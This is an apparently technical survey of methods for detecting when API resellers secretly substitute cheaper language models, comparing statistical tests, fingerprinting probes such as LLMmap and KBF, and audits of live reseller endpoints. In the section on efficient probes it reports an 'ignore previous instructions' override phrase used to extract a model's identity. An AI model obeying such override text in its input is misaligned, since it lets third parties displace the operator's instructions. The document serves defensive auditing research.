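Substitutes closely related to the claimed model are hard to detect because the claimed model could easily have written most of their answers. Gao and colleagues estimated distances between 13 models and found that models from the same family wrote more similar text than models of the same size. A seller who replaces a large model with a smaller one from the same family therefore saves money and makes the substitution harder to detect. If only one in 20 of a substitute's answers scores above 3, an audit of 200 requests at ρ = 0.10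 will contain about one such answer, far below any of the thresholds.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested how well even smaller differences can be detected. The researchers made 58 altered copies of each of five models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise, often in tiny amounts. They measured how often a test gave a higher score to an altered copy than to the original, where guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time. The MMD test succeeded 67 percent of the time using about 20,000 output tokens, while a test based on log-probabilities succeeded 91.5 percent of the time using 20. But only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

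No statistic can avoid this problem entirely when the auditor sees only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) analyzes the best possible test on the first token of an answer. For small changes to a model's weights, the test's power depends on the size of the change multiplied by the square root of the number of answers. Detecting a change half as large therefore requires four times as many answers.

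Their experiments, on similar altered copies, also measured how detection rates vary with cost. With the temperature at zero, an MMD test run every hour for a year detected the change 61 percent of the time at a cost of $2.20 and 88 percent at $67. The researchers reached 90 percent for $2.20 by choosing prompts for which the model gives two first tokens nearly equal probability, so that a slight change in the weights can change which one it returns. A seller gains nothing from most of the changes in these two studies, so an auditor looking for cheap substitutes usually has an easier task.

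### Why longer answers usually help

Small deviations from the claimed model are easier to detect in longer answers. Suppose each token from a substitute is on average 0.2 standard deviations more surprising than expected under the claimed model. The total excess grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The average *z* is therefore 0.2 × √30, or about 1.1, for a 30-token answer and 0.2 × √400, or 4.0, for a 400-token answer. With a cutoff of 3, the test would typically flag only the longer answer.

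That probably explains most of the gain from long answers in *API-TAIL*, but the long-answer requests also used each provider's default settings, so the results can't separate the two effects.

The settings may also explain why the test failed on long answers from the developer's platform. A host can discard unlikely tokens by default, and an answer without them seldom scores above 3, whichever model produced it. The test counts only answers that are too surprising, so it misses a substitute whose text is too predictable. RUT would give such answers low percentiles, but it might also flag an honest host that samples conservatively.

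The auditor needs the claimed model's full set of token probabilities to benefit from long answers. Using only the 20 most likely tokens at each position cut the test's power on long Qwen answers at ρ = 0.10 from 69 to 8 percent, but didn't change the results for short answers. Many endpoints that return log-probabilities return only the top 20, so an auditor can't use log-probabilities bought from another host in place of a local copy of the model.

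Longer answers help the MMD test less, because the Hamming kernel compares answers position by position, and two answers that diverge early are unlikely to match later. Gao and colleagues held the number of answers at 250 and raised their length from 1 to 50 tokens. The test based on exact matches lost its power quickly, while the Hamming test kept more of its power than most of the others.

### What the tests cost and when to use them

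The answers themselves are cheap, and most of the expense lies in the reference.

| Test | Answers bought from the seller | Reference work | Works on Claude or GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 250, ten for each of 25 prompts | 250 answers, local or bought | Yes |
| RUT | 100, one per prompt | 10,000 local answers | No |
| API-TAIL | 200, one per prompt | 16,000 to 76,000 local answers for calibration, then scoring | No |

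In 2024, Gao and colleagues paid 14 to 93 cents per audit at the most expensive endpoint they tested, depending on the length of the answers. For a proprietary model, the auditor also has to buy the reference answers. Miao and colleagues give the list price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At that price, 250 answers of 50 tokens to 60-token prompts cost about 31 cents. Buying the same number of answers from a relay that charges a tenth of the list price would add about 3 cents. Both costs would rise if the model writes out reasoning before answering.

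RUT needs less than half as many purchased answers, but the local model has to generate up to 300,000 tokens for them. Zhu and colleagues did this on one graphics card with models of up to 11 billion weights. A much larger model would need several cards. The auditor can reduce the local computation per audit by sending the same 100 prompts to several unrelated hosts and comparing all their answers with one set of reference answers.

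Calibration is the largest initial task in *API-TAIL*. For Qwen, the researchers generated four answers to each of 1,000 prompts under each of 18 or 19 configurations. They used fewer prompts for Gemma. After that, each audit needs only a few minutes of scoring, because the test compares the seller's text directly with the model's probabilities and needs no new reference answers for each prompt. RUT would take less work for an auditor who checks one host once, but the time saved on each audit would make up for calibration if the auditor checked dozens of hosts selling the same model.

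API-TAIL has the best evidence behind it for detecting a host that replaces an open-weight model only some of the time. It is poor at finding undisclosed 4-bit weights, because they count as legitimate in its pool. RUT with a 16-bit reference is better for that if the auditor knows the host's sampling settings. For Claude or GPT, the auditor can use Model Equality Testing or the short multiple-choice questions of Miao and colleagues, since neither requires the model's weights.

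An auditor who runs more than one test has to divide the false-alarm rate between them. Two tests at 2.5 percent each will together flag an honest endpoint at most 5 percent of the time. When Gao and colleagues tested some endpoints with three sets of prompts, they divided a false-alarm rate of 1 percent by three and failed an endpoint if any of the three tests rejected it.

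## Probes designed to identify a model

The tests described so far use ordinary prompts, and each answer reveals little about which model wrote it. An auditor can learn more from each request by asking questions that different models answer differently. A few well-chosen questions may be enough to identify the model. The main methods don't require access to its weights, so an auditor can use most of them on Claude or GPT. The drawback is that customers rarely ask such questions.

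### Asking the model its name

The obvious probe is to ask the model what it is. A provider can defeat this with one sentence in the system prompt, which the model reads before the customer's question. When Cai and colleagues told other models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models occasionally slipped. One reply, for example, named Mistral AI as the developer, "not Meta AI", but an auditor can't count on such slips.

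Asking a model what it is works poorly even when nobody interferes. Cai and colleagues asked several models identity questions, 500 times each, and got only family and developer names. When they asked about size or compression, fewer than 5 percent of the answers were right. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found only one model, an early Mistral release, that correctly gave its exact version. Others named the wrong company, which would lead an auditor who believed them to accuse honest hosts. For instance, a model called SOLAR identified itself as GPT-3, probably because its training data included text written by OpenAI's models.

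A model's wrong answer about its identity can still help an auditor recognize it if the answer is consistent. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identifies itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identifies itself as Phi. The auditor can tell the two apart by comparing the endpoint's answer with each model's usual answer.

### LLMmap

Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap on this idea, to help security testers identify the model inside an application. They collected about 50 candidate questions, searched for the set that worked best together, and settled on eight. A good question draws different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under any system prompt or temperature. The candidates included questions about the model's origin, requests it should refuse, ethical questions and garbled text. Refusals are informative because different models word them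 differently and system prompts rarely change them.

The software compares the answers in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The software joins each question's list to its answer's list.
3. A small neural network condenses all eight pairs into one signature of 384 numbers. Its training rewards similar signatures for the same model under different settings, and different signatures for different models.
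4. The software finds the closest signature in a database of known models.

Suppose each signature has only two numbers, and the suspect endpoint's signature is (3, 4), model A's is (3, 5) and model B's is (7, 1). The endpoint's distance to A is 1 and its distance to B is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the software identifies the endpoint as model A.

A version of LLMmap trained to choose among 42 known models was right 95.3 percent of the time with all eight questions and about 90 percent with the first three. The signature version was right 91 percent of the time, and 81.2 percent for models that the researchers added to the database after training. The 81.2 percent figure is the most relevant for an auditor who wants to add new releases without retraining the network. LLMmap doesn't need open weights, since the auditor can collect a known model's answers through the developer's endpoint. The researchers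 trained on 600 answers per model, eight under each of 75 configurations.

There is always a closest match, even if the right model is missing from the database. An extra check for unknown models was right about 82 percent of the time. In their shadow API audit, Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap and marked an endpoint as deviating if its distance was more than 1.25 times the official endpoint's, even when the closest match was the claimed model. An honest reseller could exceed that limit by chance, because the official GPT-5-mini endpoint had an average distance of 14.57 and a standard deviation of 3.82, which is more than a quarter of the average.

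### How LLMmap did in controlled tests

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tested LLMmap and Model Equality Testing on six endpoints they had built themselves, so they knew which model each one served. Three served the claimed model and three served a substitute. In the table, a miss means that the method accepted a substitute as genuine.

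| Claimed model | Substitute | LLMmap false alarms | LLMmap misses | Model Equality Testing false alarms | Model Equality Testing misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 3% | 5% | 5% | 18% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | 2% | 6% | 5% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 4% | 4% | 4% | 17% |
| Overall | | 3% | 5% | 4.67% | 18.67% |

The researchers attribute Model Equality Testing's higher miss rate to closely related substitutes, which can write very similar text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the test missed GLM-4-9B, a small model from another company, almost as often as it missed the neighboring Gemini version. The comparison also favored LLMmap, because its database already contained all three substitutes. It covered only complete substitution, and three swaps are too few to show how well either method would detect others.

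Other teams got worse results from LLMmap. *KBF* reports that LLMmap raised false alarms on five of 16 honest endpoints. In a further test with role prompts, different temperatures and retrieved documents, it flagged honest endpoints in 19 of 30 trials and caught 46 of 60 substitutions. *KBF* promotes a rival method and adapted LLMmap for the comparison, so these results may understate LLMmap's accuracy. But resellers do add role prompts, so an auditor should test LLMmap with such prompts before relying on it.

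LLMmap may also perform poorly on modified models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to trace modified models to the models they came from, and LLMmap's top match was correct in five of 22 cases.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF) tests a model's identity by asking about obscure facts. Common questions reveal little because most models answer them alike, but if a fact is too obscure, even the claimed model keeps changing its answer. KBF uses questions between these extremes, which the claimed model answers the same way every time and other models often answer differently. The answer doesn't have to be correct, because the auditor checks only whether the endpoint gives the same one.

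One probe is a question about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane at normal pressure, for which GPT-5.4's stored answer is 126°C. On questions of this kind, four reference models repeated their own answers 84 to 93 percent of the time, and the other models gave the same answers 44 to 79 percent of the time. On questions about common facts, the other models gave the same answers 78 to 96 percent of the time.

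The auditor asks the claimed model, through its developer or another trusted host, to propose numerical facts in 15 fields, such as drug half-lives, chromosome counts and software release years. The software repeats each question under different settings and keeps it only if the answers agree within a set tolerance, such as 3°C for boiling points. It can also drop questions that a cheap model answers the same way.

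Even the claimed model will sometimes contradict its stored answers, so the auditor asks it all the questions once more and counts the mismatches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted about three of its 224 stored answers, or 1.3 percent. To allow for chance in that count, *KBF* uses the highest mismatch rate still plausible at 99 percent confidence, which here is about 4.4 percent. At that rate, an honest endpoint would give 16 or more mismatches in only about 4 percent of audits, so an endpoint fails at 16. GPT-4.1-nano contradicted 72 to 79 percent of the answers stored for the flagship models, which would mean at least 161 mismatches in this audit.

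The test caught all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest endpoints, nor in 28 more with new questions in September 2026. These 44 tests don't prove that false alarms are extremely rare, since a method with a 6 percent false-alarm rate would still raise none in 44 tests about 7 percent of the time. In the trials with role prompts and retrieved documents that caused problems for LLMmap, KBF caught all 60 substitutions and passed all 30 honest endpoints.

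KBF is less reliable when the substitute is better than the claimed model, because a stronger model can often answer the factual questions that the weaker one can. It missed 13 of 85 such upgrades, but few sellers have a reason to make them.

Each model had between 105 and 681 questions. The software sends them in groups of up to ten, so an audit takes roughly 11 to 69 requests. At the prices the researchers recorded, one audit cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra. Preparing 3,696 questions for six flagship models cost $7.07, and the auditor can reuse them until the developer changes the model. KBF doesn't need open weights.

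Partial substitution requires a different calculation because a reseller may send a whole group of ten questions to the same model. The auditor asks each group of questions twice and compares the mismatches with those in a fresh check of the reference. In simulations, this method detected budget substitutes 95 percent of the time once the substituted share, ρ, reached 0.15 to 0.34, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes in the same class as the claimed model, the same detection rate required a ρ of 0.22 to 0.55. API-TAIL can often detect smaller shares, but only for models with open weights.

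### Repeating a question to estimate its probabilities

An auditor can ask a few questions many times, instead of asking many different ones, and estimate how often the endpoint gives each answer. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026) sends 12 fixed prompts 50 times each, for a total of 600 requests, and asks for one token in reply. The seller's endpoint only has to return text, but the reference endpoint has to return log-probabilities, so that the auditor can learn the expected frequencies from one request per prompt. The auditor doesn't need open weights, but can't use the method with a reference like Anthropic's endpoint, which returned no log-probabilities in March 2025.

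The test measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the reference probability of answer *i* and *q*ᵢ is its share of the seller's answers. In the earlier color example, the reference probabilities were 0.6 for blue, 0.3 for red and 0.1 for green. Suppose 50 requests return 20 blues, 20 reds and 10 greens. Then D = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.09. An honest endpoint would score about 0.02 on average through chance alone. The full method smooths the counts slightly, simulates honest endpoints to find this baseline, subtracts it, and averages the result over the 12 prompts.

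For a DeepSeek model, the developer's own endpoint scored −0.0007. Six other hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and the test flagged all of them. It is unlikely that all six were selling another model, and one openly labeled its service as 8-bit. The test is evidently sensitive, but without trials on known substitutes, its ability to distinguish a substituted model from the effects of an honest host's compression or software has not been measured.

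A second part of the method checks for endpoints that are only occasionally wrong. The seller's endpoint generates 20 long texts, and the reference scores 500 tokens of each to test whether the tokens are more or less surprising than expected. One host had the smallest typical deviation of the seven endpoints but the second-largest maximum deviation. An average would have hidden this. The test requires 10,000 scoring requests to the reference per host.

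In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) uses simpler questions and doesn't need log-probabilities. His ten tasks include naming a random number from 1 to 100, a favorite color and the result of a coin flip. He asks each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 40 questions. Models' answers are not very random, and each model tends to favor different ones. When asked in English for a number up to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times.

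He compares the frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = H(*M*) − ½[H(*P*) + H(*Q*)],

where *M* is the average of the two distributions and H is entropy, here measured in bits. If one model always says 42 and another says 42 or 37 equally often, their average is 75 percent 42 and 25 percent 37. The three entropies are 0.81, 0 and 1, so the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

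Bruckner averaged this figure over all 40 questions for 165 models. Two sets of answers from the same model typically differed by 0.14, and sets from different models by 0.46. With the threshold set to make both kinds of error equally common, the test wrongly rejected 7.3 percent of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same share of substitutes. With eight questions and about 120 requests, the error rate was 10.6 percent. The substitutes were all the other models in the collection, so a seller who picks a close relative of the claimed model would probably be harder to catch.

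The test was also less accurate when the reference came from a different host. A randomly chosen genuine endpoint scored closer to the reference than a randomly chosen substitute 97 percent of the time when the reference came from the same mix of hosts, and 88 percent of the time when the reference came from another host. An auditor would therefore need to set the threshold using several honest hosts.

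The method is cheap, averaging 21 cents per model for the whole collection, but it requires the model to answer without reasoning first. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning he couldn't switch off. This seriously limits the method's use in auditing the most expensive models, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both kept reasoning in the relay tests described earlier.

### Detecting a change without identifying the model

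An auditor who has already checked an endpoint may only want to know whether it has changed since. Chauvin and colleagues detect such changes with the prompts described earlier, on which two first tokens are almost equally likely. To find them, they send very short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that get more than one answer. They then record 50 answers to each of five such prompts. Each later check takes 15 requests, three per prompt.

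The researchers set the threshold for a change at a total variation distance of 0.5, averaged over an endpoint's prompts. For each prompt, this distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of its outputs. For example, if a prompt used to return "A" and "B" equally often and now always returns "A", the distance is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. To exclude brief disturbances, they counted a change only if the average distance had been below the threshold for at least four days and then stayed above it for at least four days.

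The researchers checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had begun sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about 52 cents a year at the average price of the endpoints they monitored. The method compares new answers with the endpoint's earlier ones, so it doesn't need open weights or a trusted copy of the model. It does need suitable prompts, which the researchers found for only 78 percent of the 131 endpoints they searched.

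When a test detects a change, the host may have replaced the model, compressed it, or installed an update from the developer. It may also have edited its system prompt, upgraded its software, moved to different chips, or misrouted some requests. Several of these are harmless, and the host may even have announced a replacement, as Together AI did. The auditor should therefore read the host's notices and run an identity test.

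The method can miss substitutes that were in place from the start, and it can also miss small mixtures. At ρ = 0.10, only one or two answers in a check of 15 requests would come from the substitute.

### Why efficient probes are easy to recognize

Every method here saves requests by asking for something customers seldom want, and that can give the auditor away.

| Method | Requests to the seller | What the auditor needs | What looks unusual |
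|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 8 | Stored answers from known models | Questions about the model itself, provocative requests |
| KBF | About 11 to 69 | Stored answers from the claimed model | Lists of obscure numerical facts |
| Ventor-QTest, repeated prompts | 600 | Log-probabilities from the reference | The same 12 prompts, 50 times each |
| One-word answers | About 120 to 600 | Reference answers without reasoning | The same trivial questions, about 15 times each |
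| Change detection | 15 per check | Earlier answers from the endpoint | The same tiny prompts at every check |

LLMmap shows the trade-off most clearly. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions before asking who created it raised accuracy by 4 percent, but few customers begin a question that way. When Pasquini and colleagues simulated an application that recognized two of LLMmap's question types and altered the replies, accuracy fell by more than half. They also found that random everyday tasks, such as rewriting a sentence or summarizing a paragraph, could identify models with high accuracy but needed more queries than the eight special questions.

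Bruckner argues that his questions are hard to single out, because people ask for random numbers and an auditor can reword the request endlessly. He hasn't yet tested whether rewording changes the answers. Customers also don't usually ask for a random number 15 times, so the repetition may reveal the test even if each question looks innocent on its own.

*KBF* has better evidence that its questions can be disguised. It tested four other formats, including plain questions sent one at a time with no instructions about how to answer. Each format caught all ten substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in five honest trials. But sending questions one at a time would increase the Sonnet audit from about 23 requests to 224, and an account that keeps asking about boiling points and chromosome counts would still look odd. *KBF* acknowledges that the method offers no guarantee against a seller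 who recognizes every probe.

Fingerprints can also be imitated, as Wu, Ying and colleagues point out, so a match doesn't prove that the seller uses the claimed model.

An auditor who plans to use both kinds of test should send the ordinary-looking requests first and the special questions later, from a different account. If the seller recognizes the special questions, the auditor will already have the answers to the ordinary ones.

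## What audits of live endpoints have found

Researchers can measure a test's error rate on endpoints they built themselves. On a commercial endpoint, nobody outside the company knows which model is running, so an auditor has to consider other explanations for each result.

In an early survey in the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used Model Equality Testing to compare 31 endpoints selling four of Meta's Llama models against the weights Meta had released. Eleven endpoints failed. An endpoint could fail because it used another model, compressed weights or different settings. Later audits covered resellers of proprietary models.

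### The shadow API audit

Zhang and colleagues began their search for shadow APIs with papers accepted at ICLR and ACL in 2024. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used language model APIs, and 21 of those called at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, looked for more shadow APIs in that code, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. They identified 17 shadow APIs and 187 papers that used them, 116 of which had been accepted at peer-reviewed venues.

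The researchers chose three resellers, labeled A, E and H, that were popular, open to the public and sold a wide range of models. Individuals run A and E, and a registered company runs H. Reseller E buys from more than 54 upstream suppliers and openly labels some routes as reverse-engineered, distilled or degraded, so the researchers used only routes it labeled as official. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each reseller, 24 endpoints in all, and sent the same requests to the models' developers.

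| | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of GPT models compared with OpenAI's | Same | About 28% lower | 9% higher |
| Average accuracy loss, math and science | 9.81 points | 2.64 points | 6.46 points |
| Average accuracy loss, medicine and law | 16.96 points | 15.71 points | 14.75 points |
| Fingerprint closest to another model | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Right model, but unusually distant fingerprint | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
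| Failures in Model Equality Testing | 19 of 22 | 7 of 22 | 14 of 22 |

LLMmap fingerprints an endpoint by comparing its answers with stored answers from known models and picking the closest match. It matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between inconsistency, substitution and deceptive model claims. An inconsistency is any measured difference from the official endpoint, whether in accuracy, safety, speed or wording, and it doesn't reveal the cause. Evidence of substitution requires a fingerprint that matches a specific other model. A deceptive model claim occurs when an endpoint is sold under one model's name but its fingerprint matches another's, whatever the operator intended. Findings of substitution and deceptive claims both depend on the fingerprint match, so a wrong match would undermine both.

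The 11 mismatches differ in how well they fit the idea of a seller cutting costs.

| Closest match | Endpoints | Would the swap save money at list prices? |
|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model | GPT-5 at A and E, GPT-4o-mini at H, DeepSeek-Chat at H | Probably |
| A more expensive sibling | GPT-4o-mini at A, GPT-5-mini at H, Gemini-2.0-flash at A and E | No |
| The same model without reasoning | DeepSeek-Reasoner at A and H | Yes, through shorter answers |
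| An older release | DeepSeek-Chat at A | Unclear |

Google charged three times as much for Gemini-2.5-flash's input as for Gemini-2.0-flash's, and six times as much for its output, according to the price list in Zhang and colleagues' paper. Yet the paper calls Gemini-2.5-flash a cheaper model when reporting that reseller A's Gemini-2.0-flash matched it. Reseller E sold Gemini-2.0-flash for less than Google did, so at list prices it would have lost money each time it supplied Gemini-2.5-flash instead. Reseller A charged about seven times Google's price and could have covered the cost, but it would have earned more by supplying the model it advertised.

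The best-supported case is GPT-4o-mini at reseller H. The fingerprint matched Qwen2.5-7B, the endpoint failed Model Equality Testing on both math and science questions, and its accuracy fell sharply on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B by itself, it scored 3.33 percent on AIME, against 14.44 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93 percent and GPT-4o-mini 44.61 percent, so a customer who compared only science scores would probably not have noticed the substitution.

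The cause of DeepSeek-Reasoner's 38.89-point loss on AIME at reseller A is less clear. Turning reasoning off could explain the loss, but the number of tokens per answer had a standard deviation of 9,647, compared with 3,036 for the official reasoning model and 308 for the official version without reasoning. An endpoint that never reasoned would be unlikely to vary that much, so some other fault may have caused the loss.

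### Could the fingerprints be wrong?

The share of endpoints that really served another model depends heavily on LLMmap's error rates. If a test flags a share *f* of endpoints, catches a share *s* of the real substitutes and wrongly flags a share *a* of the honest endpoints, the estimated true share is

(*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

In Zhang and colleagues' own trials, *s* was 0.95 and *a* was 0.03, which gives (0.458 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03), or about 47 percent. *KBF* reported less favorable rates for this rival method. In its trials, the method wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints and caught 46 of 60 substitutes, which gives about 32 percent. When *KBF* tested role prompts and other ordinary variations, the false-alarm rate was 19 in 30. At that rate, 11 flags out of 24 are no more than one would expect from honest resellers.

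Random error is still an unlikely explanation, because the two methods' results largely agree. On the AIME problems, Model Equality Testing also rejected 11 of the 24 endpoints, including ten of the 11 that LLMmap had matched to another model. These ten endpoints therefore probably differed from the official ones. But a hidden system prompt could have caused the same error in both methods. In *KBF*'s trials with such variations, Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 29 of 30 honest endpoints.

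### A GPT-5 that resembled a much smaller model

The fingerprinting tool LLMmap matched the endpoints sold as GPT-5 by resellers A and E to GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. Yet these endpoints scored only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, a difference of two to seven correct answers out of 90 (30 problems, each run three times). Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, solved only about three of 90, so GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to have answered most of the problems sent to these endpoints.

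Answer lengths also suggest a stronger model. On GPQA, the standard deviation of the token count was 1,457 at A and 1,396 at E, close to the official GPT-5's 1,598. It was 66 for the official GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before answering. A reseller could have falsified the token counts, but only by inventing a realistic spread.

One possible explanation is mixed routing, in which the small model answered only some requests. If GPT-5 solves 90 percent of the problems and GLM-4-9B solves 5 percent, the observed losses would put the small model's share of requests, ρ, between about 0.03 and 0.09. But at ρ = 0.09, the small model would answer fewer than one of LLMmap's eight questions on average, and the chance of it answering four or more is about 0.3 percent. Random mixing at a steady rate therefore can't easily explain both results. The reseller would have had to choose the model by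 content, for example by sending hard math to GPT-5 and short questions to GLM-4-9B, or change models between the two tests.

Misidentification is at least as plausible. LLMmap always returns a closest match, and the researchers' database of 60 models contained only two from the GLM family, both with 9 billion parameters. It did not contain GLM-4.6, a much larger model that ranked eleventh by usage on OpenRouter that November. An endpoint secretly serving GLM-4.6 might therefore have matched one of the smaller GLM models and still done well on AIME. The matches were also poor, with average distances of 20.88 and 23.50, while no official endpoint was more than 20.01 from its own stored answers.

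The resellers may also have supplied the real GPT-5 with less reasoning or a hidden instruction. In an exploratory run on GPQA, the tokens from A and E, valued at OpenAI's prices, were worth 38 and 36 percent as much as the official endpoint's. H's were worth 52 percent as much, even though its fingerprint matched GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues don't base their main conclusions on this run, but it suggests all three resellers were giving shorter answers.

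The evidence supports the claim that A and E did not reproduce the official GPT-5, but not the claim that customers were getting a model with 9 billion parameters.

### A matching fingerprint and a collapse in accuracy

Gemini-2.5-flash's fingerprint matched at all three resellers, although the distance at A was unusually large. But on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the official endpoint answered 83.82 percent correctly and the resellers averaged 36.95 percent. On a set of 571 legal questions, the resellers scored 40 to 43 points below the official endpoint.

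The three resellers failed in nearly the same way. In the first run on MedQA, the official endpoint correctly answered 619 questions that reseller A got wrong, 617 that E got wrong and 621 that H got wrong. The reverse happened on only 20 to 25 questions. On one question about a patient in labor, all three resellers chose the same wrong answer in all three runs.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers used the real model but turned off or sharply limited its reasoning to save money. That would leave the fingerprint intact, but other results from the same audit make this explanation doubtful. Turning off reasoning should hurt performance most on competition math, yet Model Equality Testing found no difference on AIME at any of the three resellers. Token counts on AIME also varied by thousands, as they do when a model reasons at length.

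A lack of reasoning also doesn't usually reduce MedQA scores that far. The official DeepSeek-Chat, which runs without reasoning, answered 932 of the 1,273 questions correctly, or 73 percent. It is a different model, but its score suggests that a capable model without reasoning would score far above 37 percent. For the same reason, a smaller Gemini model missing from the database is a doubtful explanation for the low score.

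A fault affecting the medical and legal prompts fits better. The researchers mention wrong settings, a shortened context and hidden changes to the prompt as possible causes. If the three resellers shared a supplier, one fault there could explain their similar results. A problem in how the test software handled Gemini through resellers could also explain them, though GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-Chat showed no comparable collapse. Comparing the raw replies with the prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

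Across all 24 endpoints in the audit, neither a fingerprint mismatch nor the reseller's price predicted the loss of accuracy. But when the three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints are excluded, a mismatch was associated with an additional loss of about 7.7 points, at the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05).

### Ten gateways at the Internet Measurement Conference

Lin and colleagues presented an audit of ten commercial gateways at the ACM Internet Measurement Conference in October 2026. They assembled 55 questions about math, science, geography and recent events, including 25 from AIME and GPQA, and requested each answer as a list of reasoning steps followed by a final result. Their software recorded features such as correctness, number of steps and length. For each advertised model, a classifier used the 12 most distinctive questions to determine whether an answer looked like that model's.

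The classifier recognized 97 percent of answers from the official GPT-5 endpoint as GPT-5's. Among the nine gateways that sold the model, the rate was between 89 and 97 percent at five, 71 percent at one, and 48, 35 and 13 percent at the other three.

These figures do not estimate 1 − ρ, because reduced reasoning or an added instruction can change the number of steps, the length and the correctness of an answer even when the model is genuine. Lin and colleagues validated the classifiers on official endpoints, so the classifiers' false-alarm rate on an honest gateway with its own prompts or settings is unknown.

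A gateway's scores on other models help in interpreting a low score. The gateway that scored 13 percent on GPT-5 scored between 38 and 63 percent on every other model it sold, including the very cheap GPT-5-nano. It had little to gain by replacing GPT-5-nano, so a prompt or format change affecting all its traffic may partly explain the low scores. Another gateway scored 42 percent on GPT-4.1 but 87 percent on GPT-4.1-mini, and 41 percent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 88 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Substitution of particular models better explains this pattern.

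The study also tested memory with 25-turn conversations. The user gave the model an identity and a favorite toy, later changed the toy, and finally asked about both. The official GPT-4o passed both checks in all five conversations. The model at one gateway passed one check in only one of five conversations and the other in only two. Its replies also had four different "system_fingerprint" values, compared with one at OpenAI. The gateway may have switched models, or it may have dropped the early part of the conversation to save tokens.

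A gateway can also overcharge for the correct model. Eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices implied for GPT-4o, but one charged 62.8 percent more. For the main models, 90 to 96 percent of that gateway's answers were recognized as coming from the advertised model.

The paper reports that, for GPT-4o on math questions at one gateway, the minimum, median and maximum response times are all 2.24 times the official endpoint's. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to produce such a constant ratio, which is a reason for caution about the paper's data. The identity results use different data, but they too need replication.

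### Relays that sell Claude

Zhang and colleagues tested no Claude models, but *KBF* included them in its 2026 tests of 11 relays, which used factual questions near the limit of each model's knowledge. The tests flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, and ten of those 12 were sold as Claude.

| Claimed model | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 11 |
| GLM-4.7 | 2 of 5 |
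| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 16 |

These flags are more persuasive than LLMmap's because the test raised no false alarms on honest endpoints in *KBF*'s main trials and passed nine hosts that used compressed weights. However, in the detailed results for six of the relays, two of the four flagged Opus endpoints had mismatch rates near the threshold, at 8.2 and 9.0 percent. The reference's mismatch rate against its own stored answers was 4.3 percent.

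The clearest failures were at two relays where the researchers repeated the Claude tests in three rounds. Responses sold as Opus contradicted 19.7 percent of the stored answers at one relay and 47.9 percent at the other. If each relay mixed real Opus, which contradicts 4.3 percent of the answers, with a cheap model that contradicts 75 percent, the substitution rates would be (19.7 − 4.3) / (75 − 4.3), or about 22 percent, and about 62 percent. A stronger substitute would have to answer a larger share of requests to produce the same contradiction rates. *KBF* doesn't identify the substitutes, so the results are also compatible with complete replacement by a model more closely related to Opus.

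Seven relays sold Claude in both a low and an upgraded price tier, and the test flagged the low tier more often. It flagged low-tier Opus at five of the seven and upgraded Opus at one. For Sonnet, it flagged the low tier at two and the upgraded tier at one. The shadow API audit found no link between price and accuracy, but it compared prices across sellers and models, not within one relay. A relay that offers two tiers may be charging more for the upgraded one because it uses a better supplier.

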